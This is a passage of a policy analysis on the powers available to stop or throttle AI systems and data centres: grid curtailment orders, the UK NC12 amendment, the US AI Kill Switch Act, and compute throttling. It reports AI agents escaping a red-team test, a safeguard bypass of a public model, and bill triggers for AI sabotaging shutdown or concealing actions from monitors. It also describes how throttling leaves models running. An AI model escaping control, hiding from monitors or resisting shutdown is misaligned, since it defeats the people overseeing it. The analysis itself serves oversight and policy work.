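PJM came closest to using this authority on the evening of 2 July, when conditions "nearly compelled" it to call on backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that PJM warned data centres and other large users in early July to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, both said in late July that they had not yet used the authority.

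Under the January orders, too, PJM and ERCOT did not ask data centres to start their generators during the storm or immediately after it, the property news service Bisnow reported. The most recent PJM order came in mild weather. Hayek (2026), in *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*, reports that PJM expected demand of only about 111.5 gigawatts on 13 October, but about 61.6 gigawatts of generation was out of service. Much of that generation was out for planned autumn maintenance. PJM said that its alert for 13 and 14 October required no action from consumers, according to UA.News' *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*.

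The table lists the main orders. Most of the dates come from the case pages in the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), and those for the Southwest Power Pool come from the American Public Power Association (2026).

| Order in force, 2026 | Grid operator | Did it direct data centres onto backup power? | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 January | ERCOT | No | Department of Energy |
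| 26–30 January | Duke Energy (Carolinas) | Unclear | Department of Energy |
| 26 January–2 February | PJM | No | Department of Energy |
| 18–20 May | PJM | No | Department of Energy |
| 30 June–7 July | PJM | No, but it told them to be ready | Department of Energy |
| From 14 July | PJM | No | Department of Energy |
| 26 July–3 August | Southwest Power Pool | Not in the first days | American Public Power Association |
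| From 1 September | PJM | Unclear | Department of Energy |
| 13–16 October | PJM | Unclear | Hayek |

The lists of generators that operators must send to the department would settle the unclear cases, since the orders only authorise operators to act and do not show whether they did. On 1 October the Congressional Research Service still described the extent of actual use as unclear. The American Public Power Association states that backup generation "was used" in Florida in February, when the department issued three emergency orders there, but that does not establish that any data centre took part.

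State records may also be incomplete. According to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*, Virginia's environment department did not know how many generators might start under PJM's January order, because data centres need not notify it when they run them. The best-supported reading is that PJM and ERCOT, which cover the largest concentrations of data centres, had prepared to use this power several times but, at least until late July, had never used it.

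### Why these powers are practical

Grid operators can measure an emergency, whereas officials deciding whether an AI system has escaped human control would have no comparable measure. When PJM applied for its October order, it forecast that it would come within 900 megawatts of its reserve margin on the 14th. Engineers can dispute such a forecast, but they agree on what it measures and on roughly what should happen if reserves run out. Weather forecasts also give grid operators time to obtain legal authority. PJM applied three days before its June order and one day before its October order, and both orders were in place before the demand arrived.

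Texas has gone furthest in preparing equipment. Once a utility has fitted the switchgear and agreed a protocol, it does not need data centre staff to cooperate during a blackout. PJM's procedure still depends on several companies passing on a message within minutes, and no real emergency has tested whether data centres would respond in time. Demand response, which PJM used during the July heatwave, is the reliable part of the system so far.

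Data centre operators can also roughly predict when they will be told to use backup generators. Grid operators first buy power on the market and pay customers to use less, and PJM would order data centres onto generators before it disconnected households. A data centre can follow the public alerts, check its fuel and postpone work before the order arrives. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told Hoplamazian that the federal orders were "probably a win-win", because running generators costs a data centre money but helps avoid outages and the resulting bad publicity. People living nearby may disagree, since the generators pollute more than grid power does and emissions during an emergency do not count towards a site's limits.

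The interruptions are also short, which makes compliance easier to accept. The backup-generator orders in the table lasted days, and an operator would use the authority they grant only during the worst hours. But the statute does not guarantee that interruptions will stay short. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, though the department can renew it as often as it considers necessary.

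The department first ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open in May 2025, for 90 days. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down that order, holding that the section covers only grid risks that call for an immediate response from the department. Two months later the department issued another order, lasting until February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). The backup-generator orders look safer under the court's reading, because grid operators requested them for particular days of extreme weather or scarce supply. A standing order to keep data centres off the grid for a whole season would be much harder to defend.

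Repeated orders would not solve the underlying shortage. Junbo Zhao, a power systems engineer at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that calling on generators in every heatwave was not a long-term solution. He wanted more generation, technology to relieve congested lines and better coordination between data centres and grid operators.

### The computing continues on generators

A data centre that moves onto its own generators relieves the grid without necessarily doing any less computing. If a 100-megawatt site switches over completely, the grid has 100 more megawatts for other customers and every server can keep working. PJM's June request describes large sites relying on their own generators rather than grid power. This is close to ideal in an electricity shortage, because hospitals and banks that rent the machines can keep using them without interruption.

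The Texas provision on backup generators also lets a site keep computing, because a customer can comply by starting its generators. Computing falls only if the customer instead reduces load by slowing or pausing its machines. Disconnection during load shedding is more forceful but cuts only the grid supply. A dangerous AI system at a site with full backup could keep running through any of these measures.

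## Legal powers to order an AI system or data centre to stop

An official who wants to stop a dangerous AI system, not just cut grid power to the building, has to send the order to whoever controls the computing. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law written for that purpose, though both have proposals before them. But the US government issued such an order in June 2026, using export-control powers.

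### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Perez recounts that Anthropic had released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Claude Fable 5, which the public could use from 9 June, was the same model with classifiers, programs that screened each request and diverted any that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

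Three days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those it employed. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so Americans lost access too.

The government cited a demonstrated method of getting past the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national security finding and did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

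Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the evidence. A stop within hours was reasonable if the bypass gave attackers much better help than they could get elsewhere. If attackers could get the same help from rival models, withdrawing these two protected very little and cut off people who were using them for defence.

The government loosened its limits on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that the reopening happened in stages and depended on evidence, and that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to reopen.

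OpenAI also delayed releasing its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest. The government's leverage over OpenAI came from voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive recognised the risks of advanced models but did not specify who could order a halt, and it explicitly stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval before release.

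### What existing AI laws provide

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of those requirements fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve or when operation could resume. Perez argues that a law on stopping has to settle what can technically be interrupted, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

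The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. But it does not specify in enough detail who should press the button, when they should press it, what a safe state is or who is accountable if nobody acts. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Both provisions concern the service, so they are poor guides to what officials could demand from the owner of a data centre full of rented servers.

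American states have passed AI laws too, but these require companies to report, assess or disclose risks and give officials no power to interrupt a running system. California's legislature came closer in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, but the governor vetoed the bill.

The survey probably understates what governments can do, because it counts only instruments about AI. The Commerce Department stopped two models with a power that is not specific to AI, and governments may be able to use other general powers in a similar way. The low count is therefore better evidence of a lack of planning for how to stop AI than of a lack of legal authority to order it.

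### Britain's "last-resort" amendment

The most detailed proposal for shutting down data centres is an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it for the Commons debate in June 2026, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data centre makes available. Even if the amendment passed, the power would not exist until ministers made the regulations.

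The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of at least one of the computer systems or networks that the bill protects.
2. The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant degradation of national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

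This threshold is lower than the name suggests. Suppose criminals use a popular chatbot to write software that disables hospital computers across several regions. The chatbot contributed to the compromise, and the clause covers "non-autonomous" use, which includes a tool that people control. Disruption to hospitals on that scale would satisfy the third condition. The minister could then order the chatbot, or the building that hosts it, to shut down, even though the chatbot had only followed its users' instructions and the criminals no longer needed it.

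In another respect, the trigger is too narrow, because the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a company's internal test would not qualify, however much damage it did.

The regulations would have to require operators of data centres used for AI to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown order and a secure channel for receiving it. Operators would also have to hold regular exercises to show that they could receive and carry out an order, which would make something like the test order described earlier compulsory. Failing to meet any of these requirements would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or might be about to, the regulations could allow officials to close the premises, turn off systems or take any other action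 necessary to control the risk.

Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to lay a report before Parliament containing the order and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause makes no exception for secret material. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) describes a separate power in the bill that would let the Technology Secretary require specific, proportionate measures against cyber threats to national security, such as closer monitoring. The government has been more cautious with these directions. According to a ministerial letter recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), it would lay copies in Parliament by default, but could use other forms of scrutiny where national security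 prevented that. Much of the evidence in an AI emergency would probably be classified, so a report under NC12 might have to omit the most important parts.

Operators could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The clause provides this right when officials take enforcement action over a suspected offence, but does not mention it for the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed at once might therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than one that officials had to shut down, unless the regulations or ordinary judicial review provided a similar remedy.

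Before restarting, an operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence. The clause does not specify who would approve the restart or how long a shutdown could last.

NC12 would also require a government report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a page from the campaign group behind the proposal, suggests that this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. It quotes Sobel's argument that such a system, if beyond human control, could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. That risk is a reason to have a shutdown power ready, but most events that would meet NC12's three conditions are far more ordinary.

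### The Lords version and the government's reply

MPs never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that on 16 June the Commons voted down three other amendments and then passed the bill without a division. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe.

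The peers' version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), places the same duties on AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. This is an improvement, because a provider can usually stop one model without interrupting the data centre's other customers. Unlike NC12, the peers' version also sets penalties of up to two years in prison, a fine or both for an operator or provider that fails to meet the requirements.

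The Lords version now partly covers unreleased models. An emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public could use it. But the minister could order an individual AI system to stop only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. To stop an escaped test model, the minister would have to order the whole data centre to shut down, which is more disruptive.

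The peers also made a drafting mistake. They inserted a new subsection on penalties without updating the references that follow, so the provisions on written notice and the High Court now refer to the wrong subsections. Parliament could easily correct this, but until it did, the operator's right to challenge a shutdown would be unclear.

Clement-Jones also proposed giving the AI Security Institute, a government body, power to set safety standards for the most advanced models, inspect those models, and suspend or restrict any that failed to conform. The institute could act when a model's capabilities posed a material risk to essential systems, even if no such system had been compromised. It could therefore stop a model earlier than the minister could, and on technical grounds the developer knew in advance.

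The government resisted the shutdown clause, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. This is true, since closing a British data centre would not affect models hosted abroad. But the clause would authorise orders against particular sites and systems, and the government's reply does not show that such orders would be useless. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related argument from the technology industry, which welcomed the effort but also wanted British firms to depend less on foreign technology.

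On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to establish how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. Such inspections could supply evidence for a shutdown order, but neither account describes a power to issue one.

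The bill finished its committee stage in the Lords in September and reached report stage, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It was still open to amendment in late October, and the shutdown power remained a proposal without government support.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill is aimed at companies that operate AI models and does not provide for orders to landlords or utilities.

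It covers only models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. The company must operate the model or a system that incorporates it, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Models that a company operates or offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

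The revenue test would leave out some dangerous cases. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical, which retrains a licensed model for cyber operations, would probably earn too little to be covered. The law would not cover a new laboratory in its first year of sales, or a company that used its model only internally, for as long as it did so. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, so it could close some of these gaps by rule.

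Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from serving users, end all access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is too slow to prompt an emergency order. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and under a 15-day limit it could have waited much longer before telling the government.

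When writing the rules, the department would have to consider graduated responses to a credible risk. A company might first slow the model, limit who can use it or reduce its computing power, then disable a capability, suspend the model and finally shut it down. It might also move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk that any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

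The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Any of four events would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
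- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires any harm. This lets the government act early, but the fourth is so broad that it could cover trivial failures. For example, an AI agent that deletes a customer's old files when asked to sort them might be pursuing an unintended goal. The bill lists more serious examples, such as gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. The main protection against an excessive order is therefore that it must be proportionate.

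A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of its operation). Investigators would need both to find out what went wrong, and the company would need the weights to restore the model after a false alarm. The company would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic check.

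Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue test would owe fines equal to that revenue after disobeying an order for 25 days.

The company could petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. The department would have five days to decide, and the petition would count as refused if it did not respond. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline for it. It provides no compensation for a mistaken shutdown, no expiry date for orders and no procedure for restarting.

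### Would the bill reach the Hugging Face attack?

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill was unveiled days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The timing drew attention to the bill, but the attack can hardly have prompted the text, which is stamped 13 July. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July and adds that the sponsors also cited the June directive against Anthropic.

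The bill may not cover that attack, the most serious known escape of AI agents. It counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the agents broke out. (Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws.) On a literal reading, the Secretary would have had no grounds for an order.

On the other hand, there is a reasonable argument that the agents' activity was no longer red-teaming once they had reached the open internet and entered another company's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment. However, OpenAI's lawyers could have relied instead on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments.

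Some exemption makes sense because testers try to make models lie or resist shutdown, and without one every successful test could become a reportable incident. Congress could still protect testing by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

### Comparison with electricity curtailment

Orders to curtail electricity use, such as those available under Texas Senate Bill 6, are the nearest working equivalent to a power to order an AI system or data centre to stop. The table compares them with NC12 and H.R. 9917 as drafted.

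| | UK amendment NC12 | US AI Kill Switch Act | Electricity curtailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed amendment | Bill | Law in Texas, temporary federal orders elsewhere |
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Reserves running short, or load shedding |
| Who decides | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security | Grid operator, under powers granted in advance |
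| Notice to the site or company | None specified before an order | None specified before an order | Public alerts and direct warnings where possible |
| Equipment | Compulsory, details left to regulations | Compulsory ability to stop the model | In Texas, ready before a new large site connects |
| Testing | Regular exercises | No drills, but checks after an order | Paid reductions often used, backup-generator orders little tried |
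| Compensation | High Court may order it | None | Payment for customers who volunteer |
| Restart | After a report and preventive measures | No procedure | When supply recovers |

NC12 is stronger on drills than the electricity rules. Drills matter more for an order that officials might give only once in a decade. NC12's weakness is that it relies on the data centre to obey. A Texas utility can cut the power by opening a switch outside the site, but a minister whose order went unanswered would have to send people to the building.

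A power shortage ends when generators return or demand drops, which the grid operator can see on its instruments. But before an AI shutdown can end, somebody has to judge that the developer has fixed the fault and that no copies are still running elsewhere. H.R. 9917 leaves that judgement entirely open, so a model could stay off because no official wanted to take responsibility for restoring it. The return of Fable 5, in which the developer fixed a specific flaw and access resumed in stages, offers a rough template.

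### How much evidence should an order need?

Officials facing a possible AI emergency would have logs, expert opinions and perhaps a warning from the developer, and they might have an hour to decide. Neither a "reasonable grounds to believe" test nor a requirement to determine that an incident "has occurred" specifies how sure they must be.

One way to think about it is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *H* the harm if it is genuine and nobody acts, *e* the chance that the order would prevent that harm, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Ordering a shutdown reduces expected losses when

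*p × e × H > C*, or equivalently *p > C / (e × H)*.

If closing a data centre would cost £100 million and have an 80 per cent chance of preventing an attack that would cost £5 billion, the order is worthwhile when the probability of a genuine emergency exceeds 2.5 per cent. If copies of the system are probably running elsewhere, so that closure has only a 20 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If suspending a single model would cost £10 million and have the original 80 per cent chance of working, the threshold is only 0.25 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a narrower order should need less evidence, whereas NC12 sets the same test for stopping one model as for closing a building.

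The calculation leaves out what happens after repeated mistakes. If officials acted every time the probability was just over 2.5 per cent, about 39 of every 40 orders would be false alarms. Operators would soon start to delay and argue, which would make the one justified order less likely to work. An attacker could also fake signs of an escaped AI system to trick a government into closing a data centre. A law could reduce both problems by allowing a short initial order on limited evidence and requiring stronger evidence to extend it, but neither NC12 nor H.R. 9917 does this.

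People can also fail to use a stopping power when the need is obvious. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have done so without permission. He died ten days later. A minister deciding whether to stop an AI system or data centre would have less certain evidence, and the shutdown would be much more expensive, so regular exercises may do more to prevent this kind of failure than any wording of the legal test.

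### Misuse, incentives and the lack of a lawful route

A government could use the power to shut down an AI company's main product to punish the company or extract a concession from it. The more loosely a law defines an emergency, the easier it would be to find a pretext. H.R. 9917 is open to this abuse because its loss-of-control trigger is so wide and its report to Congress has no deadline. The bill also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit, which protects trade secrets but would make it harder for outsiders to check whether an order was justified. NC12's seven-day report and parliamentary debate would expose a politically motivated order sooner.

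Shutdown laws could also make companies less careful or less candid. Under H.R. 9917, a company that reported an incident would give the government grounds for an order against it. Its lawyers would have reason to classify the event as structured testing, or to wait the full 15 days before reporting it. The department would consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but disclosure would not protect the company from a shutdown.

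Compensation could also give companies a reason to wait for an enforcement order. A company that stopped its own model on a suspicion would bear the full cost, while one that waited for an order might recover some of its losses in court. Parliament could limit this by refusing compensation to operators that ignored clear warning signs. The American bill avoids the problem by offering no compensation, but a company and its customers would then bear the cost of an official's mistake.

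These are good reasons to draft a shutdown law narrowly, but weaker reasons to have no law, because the US government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without one. It used export controls, which were poorly suited to the job because they distinguish between Americans and foreigners, and nationality had little to do with whether someone could bypass a safeguard. The result was a worldwide withdrawal on grounds that the government never published. An official facing a real emergency might also lose hours looking for an existing power that fitted the case and find none.

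Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it, and an emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure level. Supervisors and independent evaluators would also have an enforceable right to see the evidence. That right would address the worst feature of the June order, because it would have let someone outside both the government and Anthropic examine the bypass and judge how serious it was.

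## Throttling: running a facility at reduced power or computing capacity

Officials who have some evidence of danger, but too little to justify a shutdown, could order a facility to slow down. A false alarm would do less harm than it would with a shutdown, and hospitals or banks that rent the machines might hardly notice. Throttling can mean any of three measures. Governments have the clearest powers to limit a site's electricity use, but this is the measure least likely to restrain a dangerous AI system.

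### Three kinds of throttle

| Throttle | Who applies it | How quickly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less electricity for the site | Utility or grid operator gives the instruction, site operator carries it out | About a minute in trials, 15 minutes under PJM's generator procedure | Law in Texas, temporary federal orders, voluntary contracts |
| Slower chips | Whoever administers the servers, usually a cloud provider or developer | Seconds | Ordinary operating practice |
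| Less capacity or access for one AI system | Its developer, or the cloud provider that hosts it | Probably minutes, once someone has found the right jobs | Voluntary practice, and a US bill |

As with the backup-generator orders, a site may be able to use less grid electricity without slowing its computers. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) adds two more ways to do this, using batteries and moving work elsewhere. According to the Nicholas Institute (2026), a research centre at Duke University, a customer could use its own storage or generation to meet even a binding commitment to cut demand. A government that wants less computing therefore has to ask for that specifically.

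Slowing the chips takes a software command to each server, which a landlord who only rents out space normally cannot send.

To throttle one AI system, its developer could run fewer copies, limit how many requests each user may send or turn off a capability. H.R. 9917 would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider such graduated steps when writing its rules. Throttling a single system is the most precise form of throttling, but somebody has to know which computing jobs belong to that system.

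### How slowing a chip saves power

An accelerator's circuits switch on and off at a rate set by its clock. Each switch uses energy, and the power that goes into switching, called dynamic power, is roughly

*dynamic power ∝ frequency × voltage²*

A chip with a slower clock can also run at a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to frequency, dynamic power varies with the cube of frequency. *GreenLLM* (2025), a study of energy use in serving language models, uses this approximation. A 20 per cent cut in clock speed then leaves about half of the dynamic power (0.8³ = 0.512).

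Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) explain in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* why real chips save less. Some current leaks through the circuits at any clock speed, the voltage cannot fall below a fixed minimum, and the chip's built-in power management also interferes. In their tests on four Nvidia GPU models, power use rose steeply only near the top of the clock range. At lower speeds, it fell in a straight line towards a baseline that remains however much the chip is slowed. On one of their clusters, fans, memory, storage, networking and other parts that do no calculation used about 27 per cent of each server's power.

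If dynamic power makes up 60 per cent of a server's consumption and the rest stays constant, slowing the chips by 20 per cent saves at most 29 per cent of the total. The saving is only 12 per cent if the voltage is already at its minimum.

The first reductions in a facility's power cause relatively little loss of computing. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested heavy matrix arithmetic on two Nvidia chips and found that each step up in the power limit between 500 and 700 watts added only about 10 per cent to performance. Occam Edge, in *Dark Gigawatts*, an investment newsletter, cites Microsoft tests in which slower clock speeds reduced peak server power by 22 per cent and performance by about 10 per cent. This helps in a power shortage, but when an official is trying to restrain an AI system, a target set in megawatts overstates how much computing will stop.

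A power limit may barely slow a model that is already serving users, so officials could not assume that lowering the limit had slowed it much. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured small language models on an Nvidia H200, a chip rated at 700 watts. When a model writes text, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and in most of their tests it drew less than 300 watts. In those tests, lowering the limit from 700 to 280 watts changed the model's speed by less than 3 per cent. The limit took effect only when the chip was producing long answers to many requests at once, and output then fell by up to 44 per cent. The tests used one chip and a software setting that left it idle between steps, so a busy commercial service would probably reach the limit more often.

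Training has a different complication because many accelerators have to wait for one another. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that slowing one phase can keep both the active and the waiting chips drawing power for longer. An operator could therefore meet an hourly power target and still save little energy over the whole run.

### Field trials

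Emerald AI, which sells software for managing data centres' electricity use, tested it on 256 accelerators at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cluster cut its power use by 25 per cent for three hours on 1 and 3 May 2025, when local demand was near its peak. The utilities required the cluster to make each change in power over 15 minutes and to stay below its pre-cut level afterwards, so that postponed work would not cause a second peak.

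The software could lower the chips' power limits, pause jobs or give a job fewer accelerators. It chose among these based on how much delay each job's user would accept. Jobs in the most flexible group could lose up to half their average speed over three to six hours, and other groups could lose up to 25 or 10 per cent. The software left real-time services alone, so most of the delay fell on training and on fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its user had agreed to.

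These results come mostly from Emerald AI's own staff, with co-authors from Nvidia, a local utility and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Before the trial, they had measured how each job responded to lower power, and they measured the accelerators' electricity use rather than the whole building's. A commercial cloud would know less in advance about what its customers planned to run.

A trial in London in December 2025 was harder in that respect, because the software had no information about when jobs would start or finish. It managed 96 newer Nvidia accelerators, with a total demand of 130 kilowatts, for five days. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster cut its power by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds of a surprise request modelled on a British power failure of 2019. *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust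 Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (TD World, 2026) gives the time as 30 seconds. In other tests, the cluster cut its power by 40 per cent in about a minute and held cuts of 10 to 40 per cent for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed.

The software met all of more than 200 power targets, but Diario TI's *OpenAI lanza en Estados Unidos un programa para aliviar la red eléctrica* notes that the grid events were simulated and that the participants reported the results themselves. Williams and colleagues list the jobs as training, fine-tuning and processing requests in bulk, which are all easier to delay than a chatbot's reply. A 100-megawatt site would also be nearly 800 times larger than the test system. Its operator would have to coordinate the cooling and electrical systems with the computers, and a fast cut in power use on that scale could itself disturb the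 grid.

A test in the United States moved work to another site instead of delaying it. Williams and colleagues ran the same model on 80 accelerators in Ashburn, Virginia, and another 80 in Chicago, using software to generate the user requests. They limited each Ashburn accelerator to 375 watts for three hours. As Ashburn slowed, the system distributing requests sent more to Chicago, where output rose by an equivalent amount. At Ashburn, answers took about 30 milliseconds longer to begin.

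That relieved Virginia's grid, but the model did about as much work as before. If officials throttled one site to restrain a dangerous model, the provider's routing software might restore the lost capacity elsewhere without anyone intending it.

### From trials to contracts

In October 2026 data centre flexibility still consisted mostly of pilot projects and one-off agreements, according to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. Respondents to an EPRI survey of data centres thought they could reduce their peak power by 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the type of facility. Google has gone further than most. According to Occam Edge, its contracts with utilities allow for a gigawatt of reductions, which it achieves by limiting or moving machine-learning work.

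OpenAI has agreed that Georgia Power may cut supply to a planned 3.2-gigawatt campus by up to 1 gigawatt when the grid is under strain. State regulators approved the 25-year contract in August. Diario TI reports that neither company has published how often the utility can make these cuts, how long they can last or how much notice it must give. The campus is not due to receive its first power until 2028, so the agreement gives nobody control over the machines OpenAI uses today. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI made a broader pledge to reduce demand in grid emergencies at all the US campuses it develops directly.

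Companies accept such terms partly because flexible sites may get a grid connection sooner. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimated how much constant new demand the existing US power system could serve if the new customers accepted occasional cuts.

| Share of the new customers' annual electricity use cut | New demand the system could serve | Average length of a cut |
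|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of one per cent is equivalent to about 22 hours a year without any grid power, but most of the cuts would be partial. In nearly 90 per cent of the affected hours, the new customers would keep at least half their supply.

Norris and colleagues call this a first-order estimate. It leaves out transmission bottlenecks and the time power stations need to start up or change output, so the real figure could be much lower where lines are already full. It also counts sites that switch to their own generators or move work elsewhere, which means much of the computing could continue during a cut.

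### Half the power still leaves hundreds of copies

A 100-megawatt site that uses 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and other overheads, can run 50,000 accelerators. If one copy of a large model needs 64 of them, the site can run about 780 copies. Halving its computing capacity would reduce that to about 390.

Each copy can also handle many requests at once. Ma and colleagues tested up to 32 on a single chip. If each copy of the large model could do the same, the halved site could run about 12,500 AI agents at once, roughly ten times as many as took part in the July incident at OpenAI. To get below 1,200 agents, officials would have to cut the site's power by more than 95 per cent, to less than 5 megawatts. Smaller models are even harder to restrain by throttling. In the Ashburn test, each copy of a 32-billion-parameter model ran on one accelerator, so half of the site could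 hold 25,000 copies.

The example overstates the effect of throttling because it assumes that halving the power halves the computing. An operator who slowed every chip would lose less than half its computing, and all 780 copies could keep running. An operator using Emerald AI's priorities would probably pause training and protect the models serving customers. If the dangerous model was one of those, it might lose no capacity.

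### When a throttle buys time

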